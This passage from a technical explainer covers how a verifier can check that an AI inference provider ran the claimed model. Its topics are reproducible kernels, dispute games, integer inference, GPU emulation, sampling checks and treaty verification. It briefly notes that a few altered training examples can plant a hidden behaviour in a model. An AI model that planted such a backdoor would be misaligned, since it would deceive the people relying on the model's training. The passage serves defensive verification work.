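A can still estimate which cause is more likely. Suppose 10% of providers secretly run a heavily quantised model, which changes 6% of tokens, while honest rounding changes 2%. After one mismatch, the probability that B is cheating is:

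(0.1 × 0.06) / (0.1 × 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.25

So B is still three times as likely to be honest. Checking hundreds of tokens would help A tell a 6% mismatch rate from a 2% rate, but A still couldn't tell whether a provider ran the quantised model deliberately or loaded the wrong file by accident, because the tokens would be the same either way.

*Forty Questions* (2026) used a method that identifies models from one-word answers. The method identified a service advertised as Kimi K2.5 as the older Kimi K2. That service answered without reasoning, while others offering K2.5 reasoned every time. When the researchers turned reasoning off on the other services, the three that returned one-word answers also looked like Kimi K2. The method therefore could not establish whether the first service was running K2.5 with reasoning off or K2 under a false name.

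Wu and colleagues had similar difficulty when they ran a statistical test on seven services offering a DeepSeek model. The official service passed, but the six run by other companies all gave measurably different answers. Of those six, the one labelled as using an 8-bit format had the smallest average difference, though the margin was well within the uncertainty. The size of the difference was therefore a poor guide to its cause, and Wu and colleagues say that text alone cannot show which component changed or whether anyone intended the change.

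Finding the cause usually takes an experiment. The engineer working on vLLM built the prompt himself and sent it to a simpler interface that didn't apply the template. Most of the failures disappeared, so he knew the template step was at fault. He could do this because he controlled the server. A customer who can send only ordinary chat messages may be unable to bypass the provider's template.

### What B would have to declare

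A could interpret a mismatch more easily if B kept a record of how it produced each answer. The failures above suggest what the record should contain:

| What B declares | What it could help explain |
|---|---|
| Exact weights, including their number format | A substituted or differently quantised model |
| The tokens the model received | A different template or tokeniser, or a hidden instruction |
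| Reasoning mode, temperature, cutoffs, seed and random number generator | A different but valid choice of token |
| Sampling code and any limits on permitted tokens | A missing likely token, or one blocked by a component like the Enforcer |
| The model's raw text and the parser version | A tool call that the parser discarded |
| GPU model and how several GPUs share the work | Rounding on different hardware |
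| Library and kernel versions | Rounding after an upgrade |
| Batch size at every step | Rounding that changes with traffic |
| Time and server group | A fault limited to some machines |

The tokens the model received are more useful than the customer's messages, because a provider may add its own text. In *Forty Questions*, the suspicious Kimi K2.5 service billed for 19 more tokens than expected. The surplus fell to one token when the researchers supplied their own system prompt (the general instructions that come before a conversation), which suggests the provider had been inserting a default prompt.

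The weights and the rows on hardware, libraries and batch size come from Cankaya's list of what a verifier needs to reproduce the arithmetic. He adds that if a server reads some texts while generating others in the same batch, it must also record each request's phase and the length of each text.

With this record, A can rerun the request under B's declared settings instead of its own. If the mismatch disappears, A can check whether B had agreed to use those settings. If the mismatch remains, B's record may be false or incomplete, or B's software may have a bug that A's doesn't. In that case, A should check the prompt tokens first, since an error there affects everything that follows.

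B may be unable to supply much of this, because it can pass on only what its supplier discloses. An agent that buys access to Claude, for example, runs none of the hardware itself, and Anthropic may process its requests on any of three kinds of chip.

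## Can different machines be made to produce the same bits?

Agent A needs a detailed record of agent B's setup because different machines round differently. The agents could instead agree in advance on every rounding step. One way is to keep floating-point arithmetic and make every machine perform the operations in the same order. Another is to use integers, because the order of addition doesn't affect an integer sum.

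### A fixed order for every sum

In the earlier example, adding 256, 1 and 1 in bfloat16 gave either 256 or 258. If both machines start with 256 and add the 1s one at a time, both get 256. This is less accurate than 258, but the verifier can check for an exact match.

*RepDL* (2025) describes an open-source Microsoft library that fixes the order of operations and rounds each result correctly, to the storable number closest to the exact answer. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to the Llama family of language models. Its library, RepOps, belongs to Gensyn, which builds tools for running AI on machines with different owners.

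A GPU can still compute thousands of sums in parallel, because RepOps fixes only the order of additions within each sum. Gensyn's *Internals* explains that RepOps kernels may divide the output into different tiles on different GPUs, but always divide the sums the same way.

The slowdown is largest for small matrices, because they have too few outputs to occupy the whole GPU and RepOps can't freely split the sums to use the idle units. In Arun and colleagues' tests, multiplying matrices of size 256 took about 200% longer than with Nvidia's library. For large matrices the extra time was about 35% on an Nvidia T4 and 60% to 70% on an RTX 3090.

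### The least capable machine sets the rule

Fixing the order of addition isn't enough, because even a single operation can give different results on different machines. For example, compilers use the fused multiply-add on some chips but not on others, and it can change the result because it rounds once instead of twice. Donaghy and colleagues, who used RepOps to train a model, made every machine round twice. Gensyn says its current inference software uses the fused operation instead. Either method works if every machine uses the same one.

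Division causes a similar problem. A processor divides by 3 and rounds the answer, whereas Nvidia's software multiplies by a stored, already rounded value of 1/3. With three significant digits, 3 ÷ 3 is 1, but 3 × 0.333 is 0.999. Donaghy and colleagues used the multiplication method everywhere. RepOps also has its own correctly rounded versions of functions such as exponentials, so their results don't depend on the approximations built into each chip.

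Apple GPUs replace subnormal numbers with zero, while CPUs and Nvidia GPUs keep them by default. RepOps can't make an Apple GPU keep them, so it makes the other machines set them to zero too. Donaghy and colleagues generalize this approach, saying that every machine should match the behavior of the least capable one in the group.

The rule makes the agreed arithmetic depend on which machines are in the group. A group with only Nvidia GPUs could keep subnormals, but it would have to change its kernels if an Apple machine joined. Some computations would then produce different bits, so the group would need to keep the old kernels to check earlier answers.

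Random numbers need a different solution. Even on one Nvidia GPU, the number at each position depends on how the generator divided its work among thousands of parallel threads. RepOps uses a counter-based generator, which computes the number at position i directly from the seed and i. A verifier can therefore compute the 400th number without producing the first 399, and it gets the same value on any supported machine.

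### Settling a dispute by checking one operation

Verde, which Gensyn researchers described in February 2025, uses these identical results to settle disagreements between providers. A client gives the same job to two or more providers, and a referee intervenes only if their answers differ. The client can be the referee, even if its own machine is too small to run the model.

Suppose A sends a refund case to both B and another provider, C. B returns `lookup_order` and C returns `escalate_case`. A can find out which of them departed from the agreed computation with a dispute game, which narrows the disagreement to one operation:

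1. B and C each send A a hash of their final result. The hashes differ, so the game begins.
2. Both send hashes of their intermediate states at agreed points. A finds the last point where the hashes match and the first where they differ.
3. B and C repeat the computation between those two points and send hashes at shorter intervals. They continue until they have isolated one step, such as the computation of a single token.
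4. For that step, each sends a list of hashes covering every operation in the model. A checks that the list fits the hash the same provider sent earlier, so neither can change its account halfway through.
5. A finds the first operation on which the lists differ and asks both providers for its details.

If B and C claim to have performed different operations, A looks up the correct one in the model's specification. If they used different inputs, A traces where the disputed input came from. An input from an earlier operation must match the output that both providers already agreed on. A weight must belong to the agreed starting state. The honest provider can prove that it does with a few hashes from a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one.

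In the remaining case, B and C agree on the operation and inputs but claim different outputs. A then gets the inputs from them and performs the operation itself. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. A can also break a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones that need only tens of megabytes of memory.

Verde's main use is training, where a job may last for thousands of steps and saving every state would take too much space. If the providers divide each disputed stretch into N parts, the share of the job they have to repeat is:

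1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

This is about 5.3% for N = 20 and 1% for N = 100. The smaller share requires more storage. Saving the weights of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model 20 times takes a few hundred gigabytes, and saving them 100 times takes a few terabytes.

The game protects A better than a vote does, because one honest provider is enough to expose any number of dishonest ones. The protection fails if every provider lies, and if they all return the same false answer, there is no dispute to resolve. A should therefore avoid choosing providers that share an owner or a data centre.

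The game requires identical bits because it stops at the first difference of any kind. Suppose B runs the model honestly on an A100, while C uses an H100 and cheats in the last layer. Ordinary rounding may make their hashes differ in the first layer. The game would then stop there, before reaching C's cheating, and A would reject any result that didn't match its own machine's rounding. B could lose simply because A owned an H100. TAO, a later protocol, uses a similar game but allows for small numerical differences.

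### What Verde could run in 2025

The first version of RepOps supported only 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. It assumed that every chip followed IEEE 754, and Arun and colleagues note that Nvidia GPUs generally do so at 32 bits but less consistently at 16. Each provider also had to fit the whole model on one GPU. The speed tests covered four Nvidia GPUs and compared RepOps with ordinary PyTorch, also in 32 bits:

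| Model | GPU | Extra time for inference | Extra time for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

With RepOps, inference on the largest model took about twice as long as with ordinary PyTorch. But most companies run such models in 16 bits or fewer, and Yuan and colleagues estimated that 32-bit arithmetic itself doubles the running time. A provider switching from an ordinary 16-bit service to this version of RepOps might therefore have taken about four times as long. Verde also pays at least two providers for each job.

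Arun and colleagues compare RepOps with an earlier method from Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in which both machines compute in 64 bits and then round to 32. The differences between their 64-bit results are usually small enough that rounding removes them. Occasionally the two values fall on either side of a rounding boundary, as 2.4999 and 2.5001 do when rounding to a whole number, so the provider records which way it rounded and the verifier rounds the same way.

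That method made training GPT-2 only 1.2 to 1.4 times slower, but it produced 18 MB of rounding records at every training step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It also needs a higher precision than the model uses, so it loses much of the speed of 16-bit training, and it works only if the machines' differences stay within the extra digits.

### OPEN-1B

In September 2026 Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. Anyone can repeat one of its training steps and compare the result with a published hash. Donaghy and colleagues list Nvidia GPUs, x86 and ARM processors, and Apple's chips as supported hardware, which covers most personal computers. The list leaves out AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

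The original training ran on 48 H100s. At each step, each GPU processed some of the text and computed a gradient, which indicates how to change the weights, and the cluster added the gradients together. An auditor with one machine does each GPU's work in turn, processing the same pieces of text and adding the gradients in the same order as the cluster did. To make this possible, Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of the training text with a single seed, so the order doesn't depend on the number of GPUs.

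At the speed measured on one server, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step. It would need more than two years to repeat all 80,957 steps in the run, so Gensyn wants many auditors to check a step or two each.

The auditors would need to coordinate, because if each one picked a step at random, it would take about 960,000 checks on average to cover every step. A few thousand random checks would catch widespread cheating but could not rule out a single altered step. Donaghy and colleagues worry about that case in particular, since a handful of training examples can plant a hidden behaviour in a model.

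Training in this way was much slower than usual. Each server in the comparison had eight H100s, and none of these figures includes the time spent computing hashes:

| | PyTorch, bfloat16 | RepOps, bfloat16 | RepOps, int8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server (tokens per second) | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 |
| Six servers (tokens per second) | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 |

On one server, RepOps was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch in bfloat16 and 6.8 times slower with int8, which stores numbers as 8-bit integers. The int8 gap fell to 5.2 times on six servers, mostly because PyTorch lost more speed than RepOps to the slow network between them. With a hash at every step, as in the actual run, the six servers processed 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than PyTorch without hashes.

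A fixed order probably accounts for only part of the slowdown. Yang and colleagues cite a loss of about 20% of matrix-multiplication throughput for one set of kernels that keep the same order at every batch size. Those kernels don't have to match results from other hardware, whereas RepOps has to match a laptop's processor. In bfloat16, tensor cores round in ways that ordinary processors don't, so RepOps probably has to do these sums on the GPU's slower general-purpose units.

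Those figures are for training, so they don't show how much slower B would answer a refund case. Inference involves no gradients, and in Verde's tests it always had a lower overhead than training or fine-tuning on the same model and GPU. Generation also spends time waiting for memory, which could hide some of the slower arithmetic, so checking an answer in one pass might slow down more than generating it.

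### Checking an answer on another GPU

Gensyn also offers RepOps for inference, in a package called the Reproducible Execution Environment (REE). Ortega, Decker and Boneville say in *Introducing REE* that it supports more than 40 open models. It can run models of up to 72 billion parameters by placing different layers on different GPUs, and according to Gensyn, the number of GPUs doesn't change the result.

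For each answer, REE writes a receipt with hashes of the model version, prompt, settings and output tokens. If B sends A a receipt made on an H100, A can repeat the job on an A100 and compare the tokens. The receipt names B's GPU, but the final hash leaves the name out because the choice of GPU shouldn't affect the result. The receipt has no hash of the logits, so A can only check that the text matches, although the method is meant to make the logits match too.

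Both sides still need the same software. Gensyn's *Receipts* warns that receipts from earlier releases may fail when a verifier reruns them with version 0.8.0, because changes between releases can alter the output. This is easier to manage than a hardware requirement, since A can keep an old copy of REE more cheaply than an old GPU, but it leaves the group dependent on one company. Gensyn's *Reproducible Execution Environment (REE)* states that parts of the software are proprietary, so A can't inspect all the code both sides run.

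The same page gives no figure for inference speed, only the claim that REE reproduces results "without sacrificing too much performance". Coverage outside Nvidia's GPUs also seems incomplete. According to recent release notes, "more operators" now match on Apple's chips, which suggests that some still don't.

### Why integers don't need a fixed order

RepOps can use tensor cores for int8 because tensor cores add 8-bit products exactly. Each product is at most 16,384, so a 32-bit total has room for about 130,000 of them, and the widest layer in OPEN-1B has only 5,632 inputs. The total never needs rounding, so the chip can add the products in any order or grouping and get the same result.

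Exact sums are possible with floating-point numbers too, if the machine keeps every digit until the end. The smallest positive 64-bit floating-point number is 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁴ and the largest is just under 2¹⁰²⁴, so a total needs 1,074 binary digits after the point and 1,024 before it. Yang and colleagues give these 2,098 bits as the width for a sum, and 4,288 bits for a sum of products. GPU registers are far narrower than that. OPEN-1B uses a much narrower version in one part of its training, adding attention gradients in a 64-bit fixed-point format.

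*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic, and Verifiable Distributed Inference* (Karim, 2026) uses integers for the whole model. Karim's program, tritify, is a product of Pelloran, the company that published the paper in November 2026. Tritify converts each weight to a whole number between −265,720 and 265,720 and stores a scale for converting it back. If the largest weight in a matrix is 0.5, for example, a weight of 0.1 becomes 53,144.

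The program multiplies and adds these numbers in 64 bits, which is enough to add over 100 million of the largest possible products without overflow. If a total did overflow, it would wrap around like the hours on a clock. The answer would then be wrong, but it would be the same on every machine because the order of addition still wouldn't matter.

A model also needs operations that don't produce whole numbers, such as rescaling a sum or taking a square root. Karim specifies exactly how tritify rounds each of these results. For exponentials, tritify uses a precomputed table instead of the chip's own approximation. Karim points out that avoiding floating-point numbers isn't enough, because two integer programs could still round a rescaled sum differently.

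### What tritify has reproduced

Karim ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on an Apple M3 Max, which has an ARM processor, and on an AMD x86 server processor. The logits for a 512-token text had the same hash on both. The hash also stayed the same when he changed the number of processor cores or used instructions that handle several numbers at once.

He then split GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, across three machines, none of which could hold the whole 427 GB model in memory. Most of its layers contain many small networks called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. The M3 Max chose the experts, and two servers stored and ran them. Asked for the capital of France, the three machines answered "The capital of France is Paris", and the hashes at all 46 layers matched those from a single machine that had read the experts from disk as needed.

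The seven-token answer took more than ten minutes, including setup and reading the prompt. Karim doesn't claim that tritify is fast. Even after he made the program almost 12 times faster, reading 512 tokens with the tiny Qwen model took 11.4 seconds.

An earlier test split another model, OLMoE-1B-7B, across six machines, including two Raspberry Pis, and the hash again matched that of a single machine. But tritify was using the wrong value for a constant in the model's normalisation, 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁵. With that value, it selected the same experts as the published model only 45.5% of the time, so the six machines had produced identical bits while running the model incorrectly. With the correct value, 508 of 512 selections matched.

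The preprint also comes from a company, Pelloran, that sells services based on the program. To repeat Karim's tests, outsiders will need the full hashes and exact commands, which he promises to publish with the code. On GPUs, he has shown matching results only for one matrix multiplication on an Apple chip, not for a whole model. He reports that N. Barry's detllm project has produced the same hash with a small model on two Nvidia GPU architectures and on processors from AMD, Intel and Apple.

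The batch can still change tritify's output bits. Tritify sets the scale for a layer's internal values from the largest value in the batch, so one customer's request can change the scale for everyone else's. Processing a text in one pass can also give a different scale from generating it token by token. Karim found that this changed the bits for the Qwen model, though not the chosen tokens. A verifier that relies on a single fast pass would therefore have to compare tokens instead of hashes of the logits. Detllm avoids the problem. Karim suggests fixing it in tritify by giving each token its own scale or keeping the scale constant.

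His tests also used only honest machines. To catch a dishonest server, a verifier would have to choose which operations to repeat and prevent the server from changing its intermediate results afterwards. Karim leaves this to future work. Verde's dispute game might do much of this, since it requires only that honest providers' results match exactly, but none of these studies combines it with Karim's approach.

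### Slower, and not quite the same model

The reproducible version of a model is slower and computes slightly different numbers, so people who want to run that particular model may object to it. At least for RepOps, the numerical difference matters less than it seems, because an A100 and an H100 already compute slightly different numbers from the same weights, and neither is the true version of the model. RepOps adds another valid way of rounding and keeps its running totals in 32 bits.

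Integer inference also changes the weights slightly. On the 512-token test, tritify's top token matched the floating-point model's at all but three positions, a mismatch rate of about 0.6%, and those three were near-ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that changing only the batch size changed the same Qwen model's top token at about 1% of positions in bfloat16. The two tests used different texts, and three mismatches are too few for a precise rate, but tritify doesn't seem to differ from the original model more than ordinary servers do.

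Small differences still add up over a longer answer. At 0.6% per token, about a quarter of 50-token tool calls would contain at least one changed token, if the changes were independent. Anyone who chose a model for its benchmark scores should therefore test the reproducible version separately. This is difficult for GLM-4.5-Air. Karim could compare only the first 16 layers with the floating-point model because none of his machines had enough memory for the rest.

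Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B in int8 because reproducible bfloat16 was too slow. By the end of training, its loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 0.2 nats higher than that of the same model trained normally in bfloat16, so it gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on average (as a geometric mean). Int8's lower precision probably caused most of this gap.

Speed is the more serious objection. A verifier can limit its work by checking only a sample of answers, but the provider has to use the slow version for every answer that might be checked. B can't answer with fast kernels and switch to RepOps when challenged, because the two versions may disagree at the first near-tie. EigenAI's slowdown of about 2% is far smaller, which makes identical GPUs attractive to anyone who can get them.

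Whether the cost is acceptable depends on the task. If a refund decision normally costs one cent to compute, a twelvefold slowdown adds only 11 cents, which is small compared with a $200 refund. A service that answers millions of casual questions would have much less reason to accept the slowdown. A could request the reproducible version only for large refunds, but B would then know which answers A can check exactly and could still use a cheaper model for the rest.

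## Can a verifier reproduce the rounding of hardware it does not own?

RepOps and tritify make the provider do the extra work, but the verifier could do it instead. Suppose agent B runs a model on an H100 with its usual fast kernels and records which hardware and software it used. Agent A has no H100, but it can calculate in software what an H100 would have produced, including rounding errors, and check whether the result matches B's output exactly.

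A verifier can reproduce the rounding of a GPU it does not own because the GPU rounds by fixed rules, which an ordinary processor can also follow, though far more slowly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes a program that reproduces an Nvidia GPU's rounding this way for a whole language model.

### Imitating a GPU in software

The program is an emulator that runs entirely on a CPU and imitates tensor cores with whole-number arithmetic. Take the three products from the earlier example, 1, −1 and 2⁻²⁵. An A100 keeps 24 binary digits after the point, so the emulator writes each product as a number of units of 2⁻²⁴. That gives 16,777,216, −16,777,216 and one half. The emulator cuts the half to 0, so the sum is 0. For an H100 the unit is 2⁻²⁵, so the products become 33,554,432, −33,554,432 and 1, and the sum is 2⁻²⁵. Both results match the real chips.

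A profile for each GPU generation sets the number of digits and the number of products in each step. Cankaya built profiles for four Nvidia generations from the measurements by Xie and colleagues and those in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*.

The GPU's approximate functions, such as exponentials, follow no simple formula, so Cankaya ran these instructions on a real chip and saved the answers. The table for one exponential instruction covers every possible 32-bit input and takes 4 GB. The emulator can then look up the chip's answer without access to the chip.

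The emulator also has to add products in the same order as each GPU kernel, because the running total at each step affects which digits the next products lose. Some details were hard to find. In FlashAttention-2, the compiler had merged a multiplication in one function with an addition in another, which removed one rounding. The order of addition in PyTorch's normalisation kernel changes between PyTorch versions.

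The last part is a catalogue of the kernels that cuBLAS selects. This Nvidia library has a query function that returns the kernel's identifier for a given matrix size and number format. Cankaya ran it for the sizes the model uses, which takes minutes for each type of GPU, and matched each kernel to one of four orders of addition. He found no obvious pattern in the library's choices, so the emulator looks them up. A catalogue of hundreds of thousands of sizes takes up only megabytes.

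### How closely the emulator matched

Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which transforms every token separately. For the feed-forward block, the emulator matched every intermediate number on the A100, L40, L40S and H100. At 8,000 tokens, a single step of this block produced 77.8 million numbers. For the attention block, the emulator matched all 71 million numbers compared at 4,000 tokens, but the detailed results list only the A100.

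The appendix also reports zero differences for a full pass through the model, from input tokens to logits, on an A100. It gives the length as "seq=32,250", which could mean one text of 32,250 tokens or two texts of 32 and 250 tokens.

The feed-forward results that matched on all four GPUs were compared with output from CUTLASS, Nvidia's open-source library of matrix kernels. PyTorch normally uses cuBLAS, which can give different bits. On the L40, with a 256-token text, 71% of the numbers from one multiplication differed between the two libraries, typically by one or two units in the last binary place.

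With the catalogue, the emulator also matched cuBLAS on the A100 and L40S at all four lengths tested, from 100 to 4,000 tokens. On the H100 it matched at every length except 100 tokens, where 37.9% of the numbers from one multiplication differed. In that case, cuBLAS had selected a kernel from the closed-source nvjet family, and Cankaya had not worked out its order of addition.

All these lengths are for texts that the model reads in one pass, whereas B generates its answer one token at a time with different kernels. To check B's logits exactly, the emulator would have to imitate the kernels that B used at each step of generation, and a fast reading pass can't replace this. When Cankaya replayed generated text in one pass on an A100, he could not tell which batch size had produced it.

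### Hawkeye and the reconstruction of cuBLAS

*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the tensor core and imitates the provider's chip, which makes the rounding records described earlier unnecessary. Boneh and Srivastava, who both worked on Hawkeye, had helped develop those records in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024).

To find the order of addition, they tested every possible subset of the terms that one instruction adds, which are 16 products and the running total. For each subset, they ran the instruction once with large numbers that cancelled out and once with zeros in their place. If the two answers matched, the chip had added that subset on its own before adding anything else. For the A100 and H100, the results agreed with those of Xie and colleagues.

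The simulators matched the GPUs on all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. The tests covered three generations of Nvidia GPUs and three number formats, but not attention or a complete model.

A verifier probably needs to know which kernel the provider used as well as which GPU, although Badash and colleagues say that the GPU is enough. In one of their own examples, adding 65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001 gives 0 on an L40S but 0.0020 on an A100. Yet their tests also found that the two GPU generations add in the same way, and within one instruction both should lose the small numbers and give 0. The A100 result therefore probably came from a kernel that arranged the sum differently.

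Yang and colleagues worked on this software layer. Their method, described earlier, finds cuBLAS's order of addition for one matrix size at a time, and the number of possible sizes is unlimited. But cuBLAS chooses from a limited number of kernels and settings. They sent its selection function 8.25 million queries to find all the choices it makes for matrix-vector multiplication, then recorded the order of addition for each choice.

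The resulting tables cover the H100, including nvjet kernels, so they might supply the order that Cankaya's emulator lacks. They could also make checking faster, because Yang and colleagues' replacement kernels run on a GPU. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether a kernel on one GPU model can reproduce the bits from another.

| Work | What it reproduces | Where the imitation runs | Main gap |
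|---|---|---|---|
| Cankaya | Qwen3-4B, including attention | CPU | Some closed kernels on the H100 |
| Badash and colleagues | Tensor-core multiplication | CPU | Attention and complete models |
| Yang and colleagues | The matrix multiplications in cuBLAS | Nvidia GPU | Attention, for which they give only a theory |

An exact emulator also has to reproduce software bugs. In the cuBLAS bug that Yang and colleagues found, multiplying a row of 8,648 ones by a column of 8,648 ones gives 8,640 on one Blackwell system. The library divides the sum among nine processing units, gives each 960 products and omits the last eight. An older version of cuBLAS gives the correct answer on the same GPU. If B's software contains the bug, an emulator that adds all 8,648 products will reject B's honest work. This bug is manageable because ordinary PyTorch multiplication doesn't use the faulty kernel, and Yang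 and colleagues can predict which sizes it affects.

### What the provider has to record

Cankaya lists five things that a verifier needs to know to reproduce the numbers:

1. The GPU model.
2. The exact weights, in the number format that the provider used.
3. How several GPUs shared the work, both when reading and when generating.
4. The software versions and any custom kernels.
5. The batch size at each pass through the model.

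Only the batch size changes often, and it is one whole number per pass, so the provider can record it with almost no overhead. The list doesn't help if a kernel uses atomic additions.

A doesn't have to trust B's record. If B says it used an A100 but used an H100, the emulated A100 will almost always give different bits from B's output. A can also detect extra requests in a batch, because an accurate emulator adds no hardware difference that could hide their effect.

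### How many records to check

Emulation is too slow for every answer, so the verifier checks a random sample. If a share p of the provider's records is false, all k independent checks miss the cheating with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of finding at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, the chance of missing every false record is 0.999^3,200, or about 0.04, which gives the 96% detection rate mentioned earlier. To keep that rate when only 0.01% of records are false, the verifier needs 32,000 checks. The total number of records hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 3,200 checks work about as well for a billion records as for a million.

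The provider must commit to its records, for example by publishing their hashes, before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise it could correct the chosen records and leave the rest.

As with OPEN-1B's training steps, a sample can easily miss a single false record. If B falsifies one record in a million, 3,200 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it, so A has to check any refund large enough to matter on its own.

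### What the checks cost the verifier

A pass through a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Cankaya assumes 100 billion active parameters and 6,000 tokens per request, which is roughly the average that the routing service OpenRouter reported in 2025. Checking 3,200 requests then takes:

2 × 100 billion × 6,000 × 3,200 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

Spread over a day, that is 44 trillion operations per second. Cankaya estimates that three large server CPUs could do this much ordinary arithmetic, and that imitating a GPU's rounding makes the work at least ten times slower. That suggests the job would take about 30 CPUs. By the same reasoning, his most demanding case, with 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each, would need about 2,750 CPUs.

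The factor of ten may be far too low for current software. Hawkeye took about 48 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro, a processor for personal computers, which is about 2.9 billion operations per second. At that rate, the smaller sample would need more than 15,000 such processors. Badash and colleagues call their code a baseline and expect to speed it up, and a large server CPU is faster than an M4 Pro, but closing this gap would require a big improvement.

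Agent A could wait for the check if it had only one case to verify. For an eight-billion-parameter model and a 2,000-token refund case, the check would take about three hours at Hawkeye's measured speed, or about 20 seconds at the speed Cankaya assumes for one server CPU.

The formula also treats the 3,200 requests as independent, although the cost estimate takes them from 50 batches of 64. If a provider falsified whole batches, the verifier would be making only 50 independent checks, and the chance of detecting a 0.1% falsification rate would fall from 96% to about 5%. The verifier could avoid this by taking one request from each of 3,200 batches. In Cankaya's tests, the text of neighbouring requests never affected the result, so the verifier could leave out the other 63 requests in each batch.

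### Where emulation falls short

Leaving out the neighbouring requests may not work for mixture-of-experts models, such as GLM-4.5-Air, which use only a few of their experts for each token. Most leading models are of this type. The size of each expert's matrix multiplication depends on how many tokens in the batch chose that expert, so another customer's text could change which kernel the GPU runs. The verifier might then need to know more than the batch size. Under Cankaya's list, the provider can record complete batches instead, but the verifier might have to process all 64 requests to check one.

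Cankaya has not emulated a mixture-of-experts model from end to end. He inspected the code for Qwen3's version and found only operations that the emulator already handles, such as matrix multiplication, exponentials and sorting. Several mixture-of-experts models gave identical bits in repeated runs. Kimi-K2-Thinking did not, because its 4-bit weights went through a kernel with atomic additions.

All three projects match results only from Nvidia GPUs. Xie and colleagues have published the rounding rules for AMD's matrix cores, and Cankaya expects the same approach to work for AMD. A verifier would also need AMD's function tables and the order of addition in AMD's libraries. Checking a service that moves requests among Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips, as Anthropic does, would require a separate emulator for each.

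Every new chip also requires new measurements, and small mistakes in them matter. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* argues that earlier models of these chips were inaccurate. The verifier doesn't need to own the provider's GPU, but someone it trusts must have had access to one long enough to fill in the tables. Access is easy to get if cloud companies rent out the chip, but much harder if its maker keeps it for internal use.

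The verifier must also check software updates, because they can change the order in which a kernel adds numbers. Yang and colleagues built a tool that could reduce this work. It compares two compiled kernels and determines whether they always give the same bits. If they do, the verifier can keep its old emulation. In tests on 51,152 kernel configurations, the tool never wrongly classified two kernels as equivalent. However, it often separated attention kernels whose outputs matched, sorting 2,720 configurations into 2,655 groups although the outputs fell into only 266.

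Finally, the verifier needs the weights and the full prompt. Agent A can get both if B runs an open model on A's own request. A can't emulate a closed model such as GPT-5, however well it understands the GPU.

### Rival states with no machine in common

A company that wants to check its own servers can buy a second H100. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had in mind a harder case, in which the United States and China agree to run only approved models and each has to check data centres that the other controls. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even rivals might accept such limits if the risks were serious enough, but probably only if each could verify that the other was complying.

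Buying identical GPUs would not be enough, because neither side can be sure that a chip made by the other does what it should. A chip from the provider's country might report a match whatever the data, and one from the verifier's country might leak the provider's weights. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) therefore assumes that each side trusts only hardware made at home. Both sides supply computers, repeat the calculation and compare the results. An emulator suits this plan because it doesn't need an advanced GPU. Each country could run it on the processors it trusts, and the answers should still agree to the last bit.

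In the proposed system, devices attached to the data centre's network cables record what goes in and out. The verifier receives only signed hashes. It later picks records at random, and the provider loads the original data into isolated computers inside its own facility. These computers release only the result the two sides agreed to share, so the verifier's machines can use the weights without the verifier obtaining them. The design is still a working draft, and it depends on guards, sensors and inspections to stop anyone tampering with the equipment.

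Sampling suits this setting because a state that breaks an agreement usually wants to keep the violation secret. Cankaya calls such a state a covert adversary. It may cheat if it expects to go undetected, but the harm from being caught even once can outweigh what it gained by cheating.

An agreement might favour kernels whose results change with batch size. Batch-invariant kernels are convenient for an ordinary verifier, but they remove the numerical trace that hidden requests would leave. Cankaya suggests that a treaty could require kernels that are sensitive to whatever the parties want to monitor.

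Baker and colleagues prefer to get exact results another way, by converting models to whole-number arithmetic. That would make GPU profiles and kernel catalogues unnecessary, but every monitored company would have to change how it runs its models. With emulation, companies could keep most of their software, but verifiers would have to keep up with each new chip and library.

Under either method, the two sides need to agree beforehand how to handle a mismatch, which could come from cheating, a fault in the emulator or a memory error on the provider's GPU. Memory errors should be rare. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 per billion hours of use, which would mean fewer than three a year among 10,000 GPUs. Repeating the check can rule out an error on the verifier's side, but an error in the original run will stay in the record.

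Cankaya warns that the agreement would soon collapse if a state treated every such failure as a deliberate violation. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for clarification, then taking more samples from the suspicious facility. If that doesn't resolve the matter, inspectors could examine the provider's records or code directly. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the provider turn off its machines during the investigation.

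## Can a check tolerate honest differences and still catch cheating?

Agent A can avoid both special kernels and emulation by accepting results that are close enough to its own. Agent B then runs the model with its usual software on whatever GPU it has, and A repeats the computation on its own machine and measures the difference. This works if rounding on different hardware causes smaller differences than cheating does, and if A can find a limit that separates the two.

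### Choosing the limit

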